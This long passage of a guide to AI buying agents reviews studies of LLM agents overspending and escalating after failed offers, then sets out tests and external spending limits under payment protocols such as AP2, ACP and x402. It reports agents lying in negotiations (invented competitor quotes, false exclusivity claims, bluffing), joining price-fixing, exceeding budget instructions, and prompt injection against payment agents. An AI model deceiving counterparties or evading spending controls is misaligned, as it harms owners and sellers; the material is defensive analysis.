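- Hearing that the opponent was or might be a person raised the median closing price by 6.7 points.
- Hearing that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points.
- Hearing only "an AI", or an AI that imitates people, had no detectable effect.

The first two estimates are imprecise. The rise could plausibly be anything from 1 to 12 points and the fall from 2 to 16, but the gap between them is clearer.

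Facing either AI lowered the median price by 9.3 points over the 30 rounds, although pairs that included an AI bid higher in the opening round, at about 75 points compared with 47 for two people. Yet both players finished ahead in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI, compared with 14.9% of human pairs. Some human pairs fell into an unspoken truce and took turns winning at low prices. The AIs had few examples of mutual gain to copy, because both players had finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 human pairs they learned from. Ferraz and Houf point out that machines built to cooperate can do better.

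Most pairs didn't escalate far. The median pair's average price was 50 points, half the prize's value, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize's value over all 30 rounds, and 3.8% averaged at least twice that value. An owner who tests a bidding agent in a few dozen contests could easily miss these rare outcomes, which cost the most.

For the typical player, just over half of the amount their own bids added to the price came from raising again while already in the lead. The descriptions seem to have worked mainly by changing how often people did this, though that analysis wasn't planned in advance. An automated buyer can avoid these raises by checking before each one whether it already has the best offer. If one company runs several agents, the check should cover all of them, or two of them may bid against each other for the same courier.

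## Testing how a language-model agent reacts when its offers fail

Most of the automated buyers described so far follow a raise rule written as a formula. A language-model agent is a large language model that can take actions over many steps, here making offers and payments. It often has only written instructions, such as "get the lowest price within the budget", and works out each new offer as it goes. Its owner can't find the raise rule by reading the program, so has to watch what the agent does when its offers fail.

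Researchers have studied language-model agents in betting games, investment decisions and negotiations. Many of the studies used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so the results should be read with the model's age in mind.

### Betting after a loss

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine. All were small or cheap models released between mid-2024 and mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

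Each game started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so a $10 bet lost $1 on average and the best choice was to stop at once. Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model could bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy with the fixed bet, and between 5% and 72% did when the model chose the amount.

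After a single loss, models that could choose their bet size raised the share of their remaining money that they bet by an average of 58%. Some of this increase is automatic, because a player who drops from $100 to $90 and bets $10 again is betting a larger share. The fixed-bet games showed a 10% rise for this reason. The average also counts every reduction as zero, which overstates the increase.

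Bigger bets cause more bankruptcies even if the player never chases a loss. To control for this, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum bet. One group had to bet the maximum every round, while the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three of the models, the group that could choose still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the maximum. This group made smaller bets but kept playing. With a maximum of $70, for example, GPT-4o-mini bet only $15 to $20 on average, for 17 to 20 rounds.

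Another experiment gave Llama 3.1 8B one more freedom at a time.

| Who chooses the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The experimenters set it at $70 | 2% |
| The model chooses once, up to $70, and keeps that stake | 5% |
| The model chooses again every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chooses again every round, up to $100 | 80% |

The jump in bankruptcies from 5% to 85% comes from one small Llama model from July 2024. In a similar comparison, letting Gemma 2 9B revise its bet raised bankruptcies only from 1% to 15%. Llama usually stopped after its first loss when its bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could revise the bet. So the bankruptcies came mainly from having a new decision to make after every loss.

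Like a gambler after a lost bet, a buying agent must decide what to do after each failed offer, but bargaining differs from betting. A failed offer normally costs nothing, and a higher one is more likely to succeed, whereas a slot machine's odds are the same for any stake. The two are most alike in contests where losers also pay. These results are a good reason to test a buying agent with repeated failures, but they can't be used to predict how often it will overspend.

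Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of different instructions in a game where every investment lost money on average. When the prompt asked the models to set their own target and stopping point, bankruptcies rose from about 19% to about 36%. With that prompt, the models raised their target during play in nearly half of the games, compared with 11% to 17% without it. Telling them to maximise their final balance had no such effect. An owner should therefore give the agent a ceiling instead of asking it to choose one.

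### One model cut its losses, but pairs of models didn't

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) found much more sensible behaviour in o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They adapted a classic psychology experiment on people's tendency to keep investing in a failing choice. The model played a financial executive who put $10 million into one of two company divisions, saw five years of results, and then divided another $20 million between them.

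On average, o4-mini gave the chosen division $14.41 million of the new money if it had done well and $4.65 million if it had done badly. In the original experiment, people were most likely to keep funding a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model, by contrast, gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen than to one it had inherited from a predecessor ($5.18 million).

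The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision over three rounds of messages. They escalated their commitment to the original division in 99.2% of trials when the prompt described them as equal partners, and in 46.2% when one made the decision and the other only advised.

Equality can't be the whole explanation, because even the pairs with a clear decision-maker escalated often. The discussion itself may have mattered. The size of the difference is uncertain because the study measured the lone model by its average allocation and the pairs by how often they escalated. The original experiment is famous, so o4-mini may have been trained on descriptions of it, which could make its solo decisions look better than they would in an unfamiliar case.

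In a last experiment, the prompt cast the model as someone who had championed the failing division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, was getting divorced and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave that division 69% of the money on average. The stock options gave the character a selfish reason to do this, so the result is clearer evidence that the prompt strongly influenced the model's choice than that the model used sunk-cost reasoning.

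Some owners will have one agent propose offers and a second agent approve them. Barkett and colleagues' results suggest that the second agent may simply agree, so these owners should test the two agents together as well as separately.

### Larger budgets and worse deals

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied haggling directly. Nine models took turns as buyer and seller of 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer was told to get the lowest possible price, reject anything over its budget and keep the budget secret unless it had to disclose it. The models negotiated over each product at five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. They ranged from the older GPT-3.5 to o3 and GPT-4.1, which were new in spring 2025.

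Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, agreed to a price above its budget in 11.76% of cases. The rate was 6.25% for GPT-3.5, 2.73% for o3, 2.18% for GPT-4.1 and 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini. Models exceeded their budgets only when those budgets were below the retail price, including in cases where no acceptable deal existed and the buyer should have walked away.

**Some buyers paid more than the retail price.** This happened mostly when the budget was 20% above retail, such as $1,200 for a $1,000 phone. Typically the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer answered despite its instructions, and the seller quoted a price near that figure. The o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek buyers avoided this mistake, but the other four all made it at least occasionally.

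**Buyers haggled less when they had more money.** The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. Some of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only agree to a discounted deal. But Zhu and colleagues also saw well-funded buyers accept a seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget. As with the parcel job, a larger budget is no reason to offer more. The simplest protection is to tell the agent its ceiling for each deal and leave the total budget out of the prompt.

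Weaker buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B on a low budget, sometimes had the opposite fault. They kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation hit the 30-round limit. An agent like that doesn't overpay, but it can miss the deadline even though a taxi is available.

### How training changed one buyer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, took a mid-sized model from July 2025, Qwen3-30B, and trained it to buy. Reinforcement learning lets a model try a task many times and makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. Here the score for a deal was

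(*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|

where *B* is the buyer's budget, *P* the price paid and *C* the seller's cost. Paying the full budget scored 0 and paying only the seller's cost scored 1. Walking away also scored 0. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a score of −1.

Before training, the model offered more than its budget in 10.35% of negotiations on new products. Afterwards it did so in 0.10%, and most of the drop came in the first few rounds of training.

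The next table converts the results into prices for an item that costs the seller $10 when the buyer can spend up to $20. GPT-5.4 is a 2026 OpenAI model that the researchers used without extra training. The stubborn seller had instructions to refuse nearly every offer.

| Buyer | Average price, ordinary seller | Average price, stubborn seller | Offers above budget, ordinary seller |
|---|---|---|---|
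| Qwen3-30B before training | $17.61 | $20.00 | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | $11.62 | $18.67 | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | $15.62 | $19.84 | 0.00% |

GPT-5.4 never exceeded its budget with the ordinary seller, but a seller who held out by repeatedly refusing offers got almost all of the model's money. A test that counted only budget breaches would miss this.

The untrained model did even worse against the stubborn seller, with an average score of −0.369. A negotiation can't score below −1, so at least 37% of these negotiations must have scored below zero, because the model offered too much, agreed to a price over its budget or broke the required message format.

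In one example, the item had a list price of $70 and the buyer could spend up to $56. The untrained model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60 and immediately raised its offer to $56. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller "I can go no higher". The seller accepted. The model's claim was false, since it had another $26 to spend, but the scoring formula did not penalize bluffing.

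For a while earlier in training, the model opened so low that sellers walked away, and the share of successful deals fell before it learned to make more acceptable offers. An owner who trains an agent this way shouldn't deploy it at that stage, even though it has already stopped exceeding its budget.

### Project Deal: the model mattered more than the instructions

Anthropic ran four copies of the office market described at the start, all at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, a smaller and cheaper model. Both models dated from late 2025.

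Comparing sales of the same items, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, but these averages cover different items, so they are less reliable than the same-item estimates.

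A folding bicycle in need of repair sold for $38 with a Haiku seller and $65 with an Opus seller, with the same owner and buyer in both sales. In the $65 sale, the Opus buyer had advertised that it had "up to $100" to spend, its entire budget. The seller opened at $75, the buyer offered $55, and they settled at $65. One sale isn't enough to measure how much the advertisement cost the buyer, but a stronger model evidently didn't keep its budget private by default.

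People with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. They gave their deals an average fairness score of 4.06, and Opus users gave theirs 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. An owner who judges an agent by whether its deals look reasonable may miss the same disadvantage.

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, including one who said "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. After Anthropic accounted for this, neither aggressive sellers nor aggressive buyers did detectably better.

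This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more, but the published statistics imply a margin of error of plus or minus almost $4. The data are therefore consistent with aggressive buyers saving $3 per item, which is more than the benefit of having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly buyers may have differed in other ways. Readers can reasonably conclude that a tough tone is no substitute for a number, but not that instructions don't matter.

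### How agents concede, and how little they gain from information

Most of these experiments have two language models negotiate with each other, so a bad price may come from a weak buyer or an unusually strong seller. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tested model's opponent with a program. The program has a secret reservation price, a level of urgency and a bargaining attitude, and fixed rules turn these into offers. A language model only puts the offers into words. Thirteen models, most released in 2026, each played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller.

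Nearly all the models reached a deal whenever one was possible. If the buyer can pay $20 and the seller will accept $10, the average result corresponds to a price of about $13 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $14.65 for GPT-5.4. A buyer using a simple formula that raises each offer by 30% of the remaining distance to the buyer's limit would pay about $16.13. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, would pay slightly more than that and missed almost half of the possible deals.

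Each model had a fairly stable bargaining style. Some opened with an extreme price and stuck close to it, some opened that way but then gave ground, and others accepted quickly. These styles didn't predict whether a model respected its limit. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes went past its limit when no deal was possible, while Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised early and never accepted a deal when none was possible. An owner who has seen an agent bargain firmly therefore still has to test whether it walks away when it should.

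This benchmark doesn't let either side withdraw a concession, so it can't test whether an agent would go back to a lower offer after learning that a failure had nothing to do with price.

**Friendly messages made the agents pay more.** The messages hinted at the program's real attitude in some negotiations and were neutral in others. The hints never changed the program's offers, and a good negotiator should have found them useful. All 13 models did worse with them, losing between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of the available gain. On the $10 gap above, the worst loss is 63 cents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents giving away too much in response to warmth and reacting badly to pressure. The effect shrank in all 11 models tested again with real Amazon products and their usual prices, so giving the agent a reference price probably helps.

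**Better information didn't always help either.** In one version, each model received the best possible probability estimates of the program's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the ideal strategy, while telling the model the true values closed the entire gap. A real buyer can seldom do more than estimate a courier's reservation price.

Older models failed to benefit even from facts about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. Some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is ideal, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is within the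 likely margin of error, but there is no sign that the list helped the seller.

The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but they used it to offer what the other side wanted without asking for anything in return. When the models had to write down a trade before each offer, deals were no more efficient, and informed pairs more often failed to agree. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. An owner can use this by calculating the first offer outside the model and having the agent make it before the seller names a price.

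In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 with people in negotiations over the price of a house. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People usually settled in the middle, at $230,000. Copies of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain.

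The models also made poor use of a strong position. When the buyer had a good alternative, describing the house and its neighbourhood in the prompt raised the price o4-mini paid from $225,000 to $235,000, which is the whole range, even though the description has little to do with bargaining strength.

Shah and colleagues tested four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to establish their conclusion that better models don't negotiate better. The studies with a wider range of models contradict it. Shah and colleagues' measures of concession speed are also questionable, because instead of the usual time-based concession formula they fitted a curve with four adjustable numbers to negotiations of only five or six turns.

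### Do stronger models cure the fault or move it?

Newer and stronger models break explicit limits much less often. The three studies below used different tests, so their rates can be compared only within each study.

| Study and what it counted | Model (year released) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues: deals above budget | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 11.76% |
| | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.36% |
| | o3 (2025) | 2.73% |
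| Liu and colleagues: offers above budget | Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 15.62% |
| | GPT-5.4 without reasoning (2026) | 0.78% |
| | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning (2026) | 0.00% |
| Zhang and colleagues: any serious rule breach | Qwen3.6-Plus (2026) | 2.06% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.00% |

Newer, more expensive models don't always do better. For example, o3 did worse than the older, cheaper GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4's breaches disappeared only with extended reasoning, which an owner might switch off to save money.

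Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found the same pattern in 9,840 simulated supply contracts between agents. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did.

The strongest group of models took 3.25 rounds on average to agree, compared with 2.75 for the weakest. Strength also didn't determine who got the better deal. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model did worst of all as a seller against other companies' models.

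Instructions had a large effect here, unlike in Project Deal. The prompts stated how much each side would lose from every extra round, and these numbers explained 90% of the differences in how the two sides divided the gain. Both agents could see both numbers, whereas a real courier couldn't. Still, the result suggests that an owner can influence an agent more by stating how much it loses from a delay than by telling it to be tough.

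**Stronger models may lie to make money when money is their only goal.** The evidence comes from Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise the bank balance. The agent deals with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and each model's score is its average over five runs (Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*).

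According to Claude World's account of Andon Labs' findings, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, got a 40% price cut from one supplier after saying it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also buying from competitors. It also quoted competitors' prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation.

In May 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that it could find no such deception by Claude Opus 4.8, although the model still joined price-fixing arrangements. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than earlier versions and fell for scam suppliers. In June, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower" (Andon Labs, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). By August, Claude Opus 5 was also inventing competitors' quotes. It noted that fixing prices might break US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements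 anyway (TechRepublic, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*).

These results come from a few runs of a simulation with an unusually ruthless instruction, so they don't show how often the same models would lie in ordinary purchasing. They also don't prove that honesty made Opus 4.8 a worse buyer, since the two versions differed in many other ways. But they show that the problem can change from one version to the next within weeks.

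The evidence suggests that stronger models have largely stopped offering more than an explicit limit, but they still overpay within it, as GPT-5.4's results against the stubborn seller show. Training or instructing models to get better prices can also lead them to make false statements, which a record of prices won't reveal.

### A test to run before the agent gets real money

The owner can have the agent bargain with simple scripts, which is the main idea of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. A script behaves the same way every time, so any change in the offers comes from the agent. The agent should have the same model version, prompt and tools that it will have in real use, but its payments should go to a dummy account.

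The next table uses the parcel job, with a ceiling of $20 and a weekly budget of $200 that appears in the agent's prompt.

| Scripted courier | What the script does | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | Answers every offer with "too low" | Stop at or below $20 and call the taxi in time |
| Refuses twice | Rejects two offers and accepts the third, whatever it is | Make a third offer close to what the owner's raise rule gives |
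| Stays silent | Never answers | Check for an accepted job, the number of views and the address before raising |
| Quotes the budget | Says "You have $200, so my price is $200", but accepts $11 or more | Pay no more than it pays a courier who also accepts $11 but doesn't mention the budget |

In the script that refuses twice, the third offer is what a courier can get by turning down the first two. The rule that adds 20% gives $7.20 and the value-based rule gives $10. If the agent offers $19, couriers will quickly learn that they can earn more by refusing.

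The owner should record three numbers for every run:

- **Offers above the ceiling.** Count every one, including those the courier rejects. The agent should enter each offer in a separate field, as in Liu and colleagues' study, so that nobody has to extract it from a chat message. The owner should also check that the message names the same price.
- **Raises per failure.** Divide the total rise by the number of failures. An agent that offers $5, $6 and $7.20 raises by $1.10 per failure, while one that offers $5, $12 and $20 raises by $7.50. Keep separate figures for refusals and silence.
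- **Price paid.** Compare it with the lowest price the script would have accepted. If the agent pays $17 to the courier who would take $11, it has lost $6 without breaking any limit.

Reading the messages from a sample of runs can also reveal lies, such as when an agent claims to have another quote but has none in its log, or calls $12 its final offer and then offers $14.

The owner can repeat the tests, changing one thing at a time. Setting the budget to $2,000 while keeping the $20 ceiling should not change the agent's offers. Making the courier's messages friendly or hostile, without changing when the script accepts, shows whether tone affects the price. If two agents will share the decision, the owner should test them together. A run of ten parcels with several early failures can show whether the agent offers more for later parcels to make up for earlier ones.

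A test needs many runs to show that an agent rarely exceeds its price ceiling. If none of *n* runs has an offer above the ceiling, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 clean runs the rate could therefore be as high as 3%, and lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. GPT-5.4 made no offer above the ceiling in 512 negotiations, but even that result is consistent with a breach rate of 0.6%, so a clean test can't replace a spending limit enforced outside the model.

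Testers should also run the same scripts with a simple rule for raising offers in place of the agent. If the agent pays more than the rule without filling more jobs, the owner can let the rule set the prices and use the model only to read and write messages.

If the agent makes even one offer above $20, the owner should not let it spend real money until they have found the cause. The owner should repeat the full test whenever the model version, prompt, tools or reasoning setting changes, even if the supplier describes the change as an improvement.

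## Setting spending limits that the agent cannot change

An owner needs several limits outside the agent, because each kind stops some failures and lets others through.

Suppose a company gives an agent $8,000 a month to buy short local deliveries. Each delivery is worth at most $10 to the company, because an employee could make it for $10. The agent usually pays $8 and buys about 800 deliveries, so a normal month costs about $6,400.

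| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per deal | $10 | Offers that rise past the value of the delivery | Hundreds of unneeded deliveries at $10 |
| Total budget | $8,000 a month | Losses larger than the budget | Losing the whole budget on the first day |
| Spending per hour | $50 | Fast repeated purchases | Slow overpaying |
| Number of raises | 3 per delivery | Long pursuits of couriers who hold out | A first offer that is already too high |
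| Permitted payees | Couriers the company has checked | Payments to strangers | Overcharging by a courier on the list |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. the same day | Later use of an old permission | Any misuse before 6 p.m. |
| Human approval | Above $40 to one payee in a day | Large payments, even if the agent splits them | Purchases that look ordinary |

### How quickly $8,000 can disappear

If the monthly budget is the only limit, one delivery can take nearly all of it. An agent that starts at $5 and adds 20% after each failure offers $7,349 after 40 failures. A courier who knows the budget could ask for $8,000.

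A $10 ceiling on each payment prevents this, but it still allows 800 mistaken purchases at $10, which also add up to $8,000. If the agent never receives its confirmations and buys another delivery every second, it spends the $8,000 in 13 minutes and 20 seconds.

With an hourly limit of $50, the same fault would take 160 hours to empty the budget. It would cost $600 if nobody noticed for 12 hours overnight, and $3,150 if it ran from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. The right hourly limit therefore depends on how soon somebody would notice.

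If a $50 hourly limit resets on the hour, the agent can spend $50 at 8:59 and another $50 at 9:00. A limit that always counts the previous 60 minutes prevents this.

The spending limit should count open offers as well as payments. If $30 of the budget is left and couriers accept five open $10 offers, the company owes $50. The system should set money aside when an offer goes out and release it when the offer expires. It also has to check the balance and set the money aside in a single step, or two purchases that arrive together could both be approved against the last $10.

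A payment system can't count raises because it receives only the final payment, not the refused offers before it. The program that posts offers to the marketplace has to count the raises. It should also check the ceiling, since blocking the payment after a courier has accepted an offer may leave the courier unpaid.

### Why an instruction in the prompt isn't enough

An instruction such as "Never pay more than $10" is only one of many pieces of text that a language model reads. A courier's message, a web page or a long conversation can outweigh it, and if the agent then requests a payment of $14, the instruction cannot block it. A payment service with a $10 limit compares the requested amount with the limit and refuses the payment, whatever reason the agent gives.

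Even rare breaches add up. A breach rate of 0.6% would mean about five breaches in a month of 800 deliveries.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants text so that a model will treat it as an instruction. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which covers Google's payment system for agents (AP2), assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, so it counts every agent as a potential attacker. It requires ordinary code, not a language model, to check payments.

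An enforced limit works only if the agent has no way around it. The agent shouldn't hold a card number that works elsewhere, and it shouldn't be able to edit its limits or open a second budget. The prompt should still state the limit, because an agent that doesn't know it will waste time on offers the system refuses.

The system also needs a distinct error code for payments it blocks. Otherwise the agent may take "declined" to mean that its offer was too low, raise the offer, and be refused again for the same reason.

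### An older model: checks on trading software

Stockbrokers have faced this problem for longer. Some used to let customers' computers send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market.

Several of these checks have a direct equivalent for an automated buyer:

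- A total credit or capital threshold for each customer works like a budget.
- Limits on the price and size of an order work like a ceiling. They can also cover a short period, as an hourly limit does.
- The broker must block orders that appear to be duplicates. For a buying agent, this would catch a second purchase after a lost confirmation.

The broker must generally keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading program can't loosen them. The broker must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

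The rule leaves the broker to choose suitable numbers, and it can't ensure that the checks are connected to the right orders. It was already in force when Knight Capital's software went out of control in 2012. An owner should therefore test each limit by trying to exceed it, for example by sending $10.01 through the real payment system.

### Google's AP2

AP2 uses signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a purchase works when the user is away:

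1. The agent drafts both mandates with their limits. A separate screen that no language model controls shows them to the user, who approves them.
2. The agent finds a product, and the merchant signs a checkout with the final price.
3. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for that exact checkout.
4. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits. If it passes, the provider issues a payment credential.
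5. The merchant checks that the purchase matches the checkout mandate. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this checkout.
6. The agent receives signed receipts, or an error if a check failed.

The payment mandate can limit the amount of each payment, the total, the number and frequency of payments, the payees and the dates. Checking the total requires a record of earlier payments under the same mandate. Because that record covers only one mandate, two mandates with $8,000 budgets allow $16,000 of spending unless another system tracks their combined spending.

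A provider may also support AP2 without enforcing every limit. Farigate, a small vendor, says its AP2 product records total budgets and limits on repeat payments but doesn't yet enforce them across payments. An owner should ask any provider whether it enforces total budgets before relying on one.

AP2 has no standard limit on spending per hour. If the agent can make any number of payments within an $8,000 total, 800 mistaken purchases could go through in minutes. The company could instead approve a new mandate each morning, limited to $300 in total and expiring that evening. That covers a normal day of about 27 deliveries, but somebody has to approve a mandate every day.

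Protection against paying twice depends partly on the agent's own software. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to use one mandate for overlapping purchases, and credential providers may reject such purchases but don't have to.

The programs that set and enforce a spending limit also need to use the same units. AP2's documentation specifies that the limit per payment should be entered in cents, but its example shows 100.50. If one program enters a $10 limit as 1,000 cents and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $1,000.

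The seller doesn't normally see the payment limits, because the payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. A merchant that acts as its own processor would see them.

### OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol

Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the merchant receives a restricted token in place of the buyer's card. The merchant first calculates the checkout total. The agent's platform then sends the card details and an allowance to a payment provider. In Adyen's *Agentic Payments integration with ACP checkout flow* (2026), the provider stores the card and returns a token, the agent passes it to the merchant, and the merchant charges it through Adyen.

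The example in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* reference limits a payment token to one charge of up to $100, by one merchant, for one checkout, before a set time. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the token works only once.

These limits control a single purchase well, but they don't cap total spending. An agent that can keep requesting $100 tokens can spend $8,000 with 80 of them, so the owner also needs a total limit and an hourly limit on the underlying card or account.

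Some payment providers may let the merchant read the maximum. The owner can avoid the problem by setting the maximum equal to the checkout total, which the merchant already knows. A $100 maximum on a $60 checkout only gives the merchant room to charge more.

### x402

Software mostly uses x402 to buy data and online services, often for less than a dollar. It works as follows:

1. The agent requests something from a server, which replies with a price and a payee.
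2. The agent's software signs a payment and sends it back.
3. The server checks the payment, often through an outside company called a facilitator, and provides the service.
4. The server or facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain.

The facilitator acts on the seller's behalf. According to Cloudflare, it confirms that a payment is valid and broadcasts it, but doesn't hold the money. It wouldn't normally have information about whether the agent's owner wanted to pay less.

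The standard x402 software picks a payment option by matching the types and networks it supports, which doesn't establish whether the price is reasonable. The owner has to set a ceiling in the wallet or in the code that signs payments. Keeping very little money in the wallet is a simple extra safeguard. If a separate system tops it up to $50 once an hour, the agent can't spend the other $7,950 at once.

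The two main ways to charge are "exact" and "upto". Under "exact", the agent signs a fixed amount. Under "upto", as Coinbase describes, it authorises a maximum and the server decides the final charge. In an example from Base, the buyer authorises $0.10, uses $0.04 worth of the service and pays $0.04. A dishonest seller could still charge the full $0.10, and it would know the maximum because the seller proposes that amount.

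In some versions, authorisations can add up. *Sign once, settle many times with x402* (Verges) describes software from thirdweb in which a $1 authorisation covers 100 payments of one cent. That caps a whole chat session at $1, but each new authorisation allows another dollar of spending.

### Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard also issue tokens that stand in for a card number, through Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Cardholders can attach conditions to an agent's purchases, and the network or the bank that issued the card can decline a payment that breaks those conditions. This puts the check outside the agent and may let one account limit cover purchases from many merchants.

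*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol alongside AP2 and x402, but Visa's protocol serves a different purpose, which is to help merchants tell an approved shopping agent from a hostile bot. It does not stop a merchant from overcharging an agent it has identified.

Before relying on a card scheme, the owner should ask the bank whether its limits cap total spending as well as single payments, and whether merchants can see those limits.

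| System | Limits it offers | Who checks | Do limits add up? | Does the seller see the maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Amount, total, frequency, payees, dates | Credential provider and sometimes the card network | Yes, if the owner sets a total and the provider tracks it | Usually not |
| ACP | Amount, merchant, checkout, expiry | Payment provider | No | Possibly |
| x402 "exact" | One fixed amount | Server or facilitator | No | Yes |
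| x402 "upto" | Maximum charge | Server or facilitator | Only in some versions | Yes |
| Visa and Mastercard | Conditions set by the cardholder | Card network or bank | Ask the bank | Ask the bank |

### What security tests have found

In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program to search AP2, ACP, x402, and Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a bad result. They found 40 previously undocumented problems: 13 in x402, 12 in the Machine Payments Protocol, 10 in AP2 and 5 in ACP.

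Several cases involve false failures. In one test of the Machine Payments Protocol, a payment succeeded but the service was not delivered. A simple retry paid again, but a retry with the original proof of payment did not. In a model of another part of the protocol, one request counted twice against a session's spending after the reply to it was lost.

The remedy is to give each purchase a permanent reference number that every retry must use. One version of ACP requires this number, but another makes it optional.

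Jiang and colleagues also found that AP2's software could accept the wrong merchant as a permitted payee if the merchant records lacked identification numbers. An owner should therefore list payees by a verified identification number, not just by name.

Most of the 40 findings concern what the written rules allow, and a company may have added its own checks, so not all of them are proven weaknesses in live payment systems. But when Jiang and colleagues tried the x402 findings on three real software packages, five worked on all three. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) likewise concludes that x402 "is not yet fully secure by construction". Weaknesses matter more in x402 than in the newer systems because people already use it heavily, with more than 75 million transactions reported in a recent 30-day period.

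*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) identifies 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high risk. In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. The agent asked for permission to spend up to $80, the user approved, and the merchant charged $80, all with valid signatures.

The demonstration needed several things to go wrong, including a faulty update to the agent and a user who accepted a misleading explanation. Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public version of AP2 existed, and their risk ratings assume no extra defences. The demonstration is therefore poor evidence of how often this would happen.

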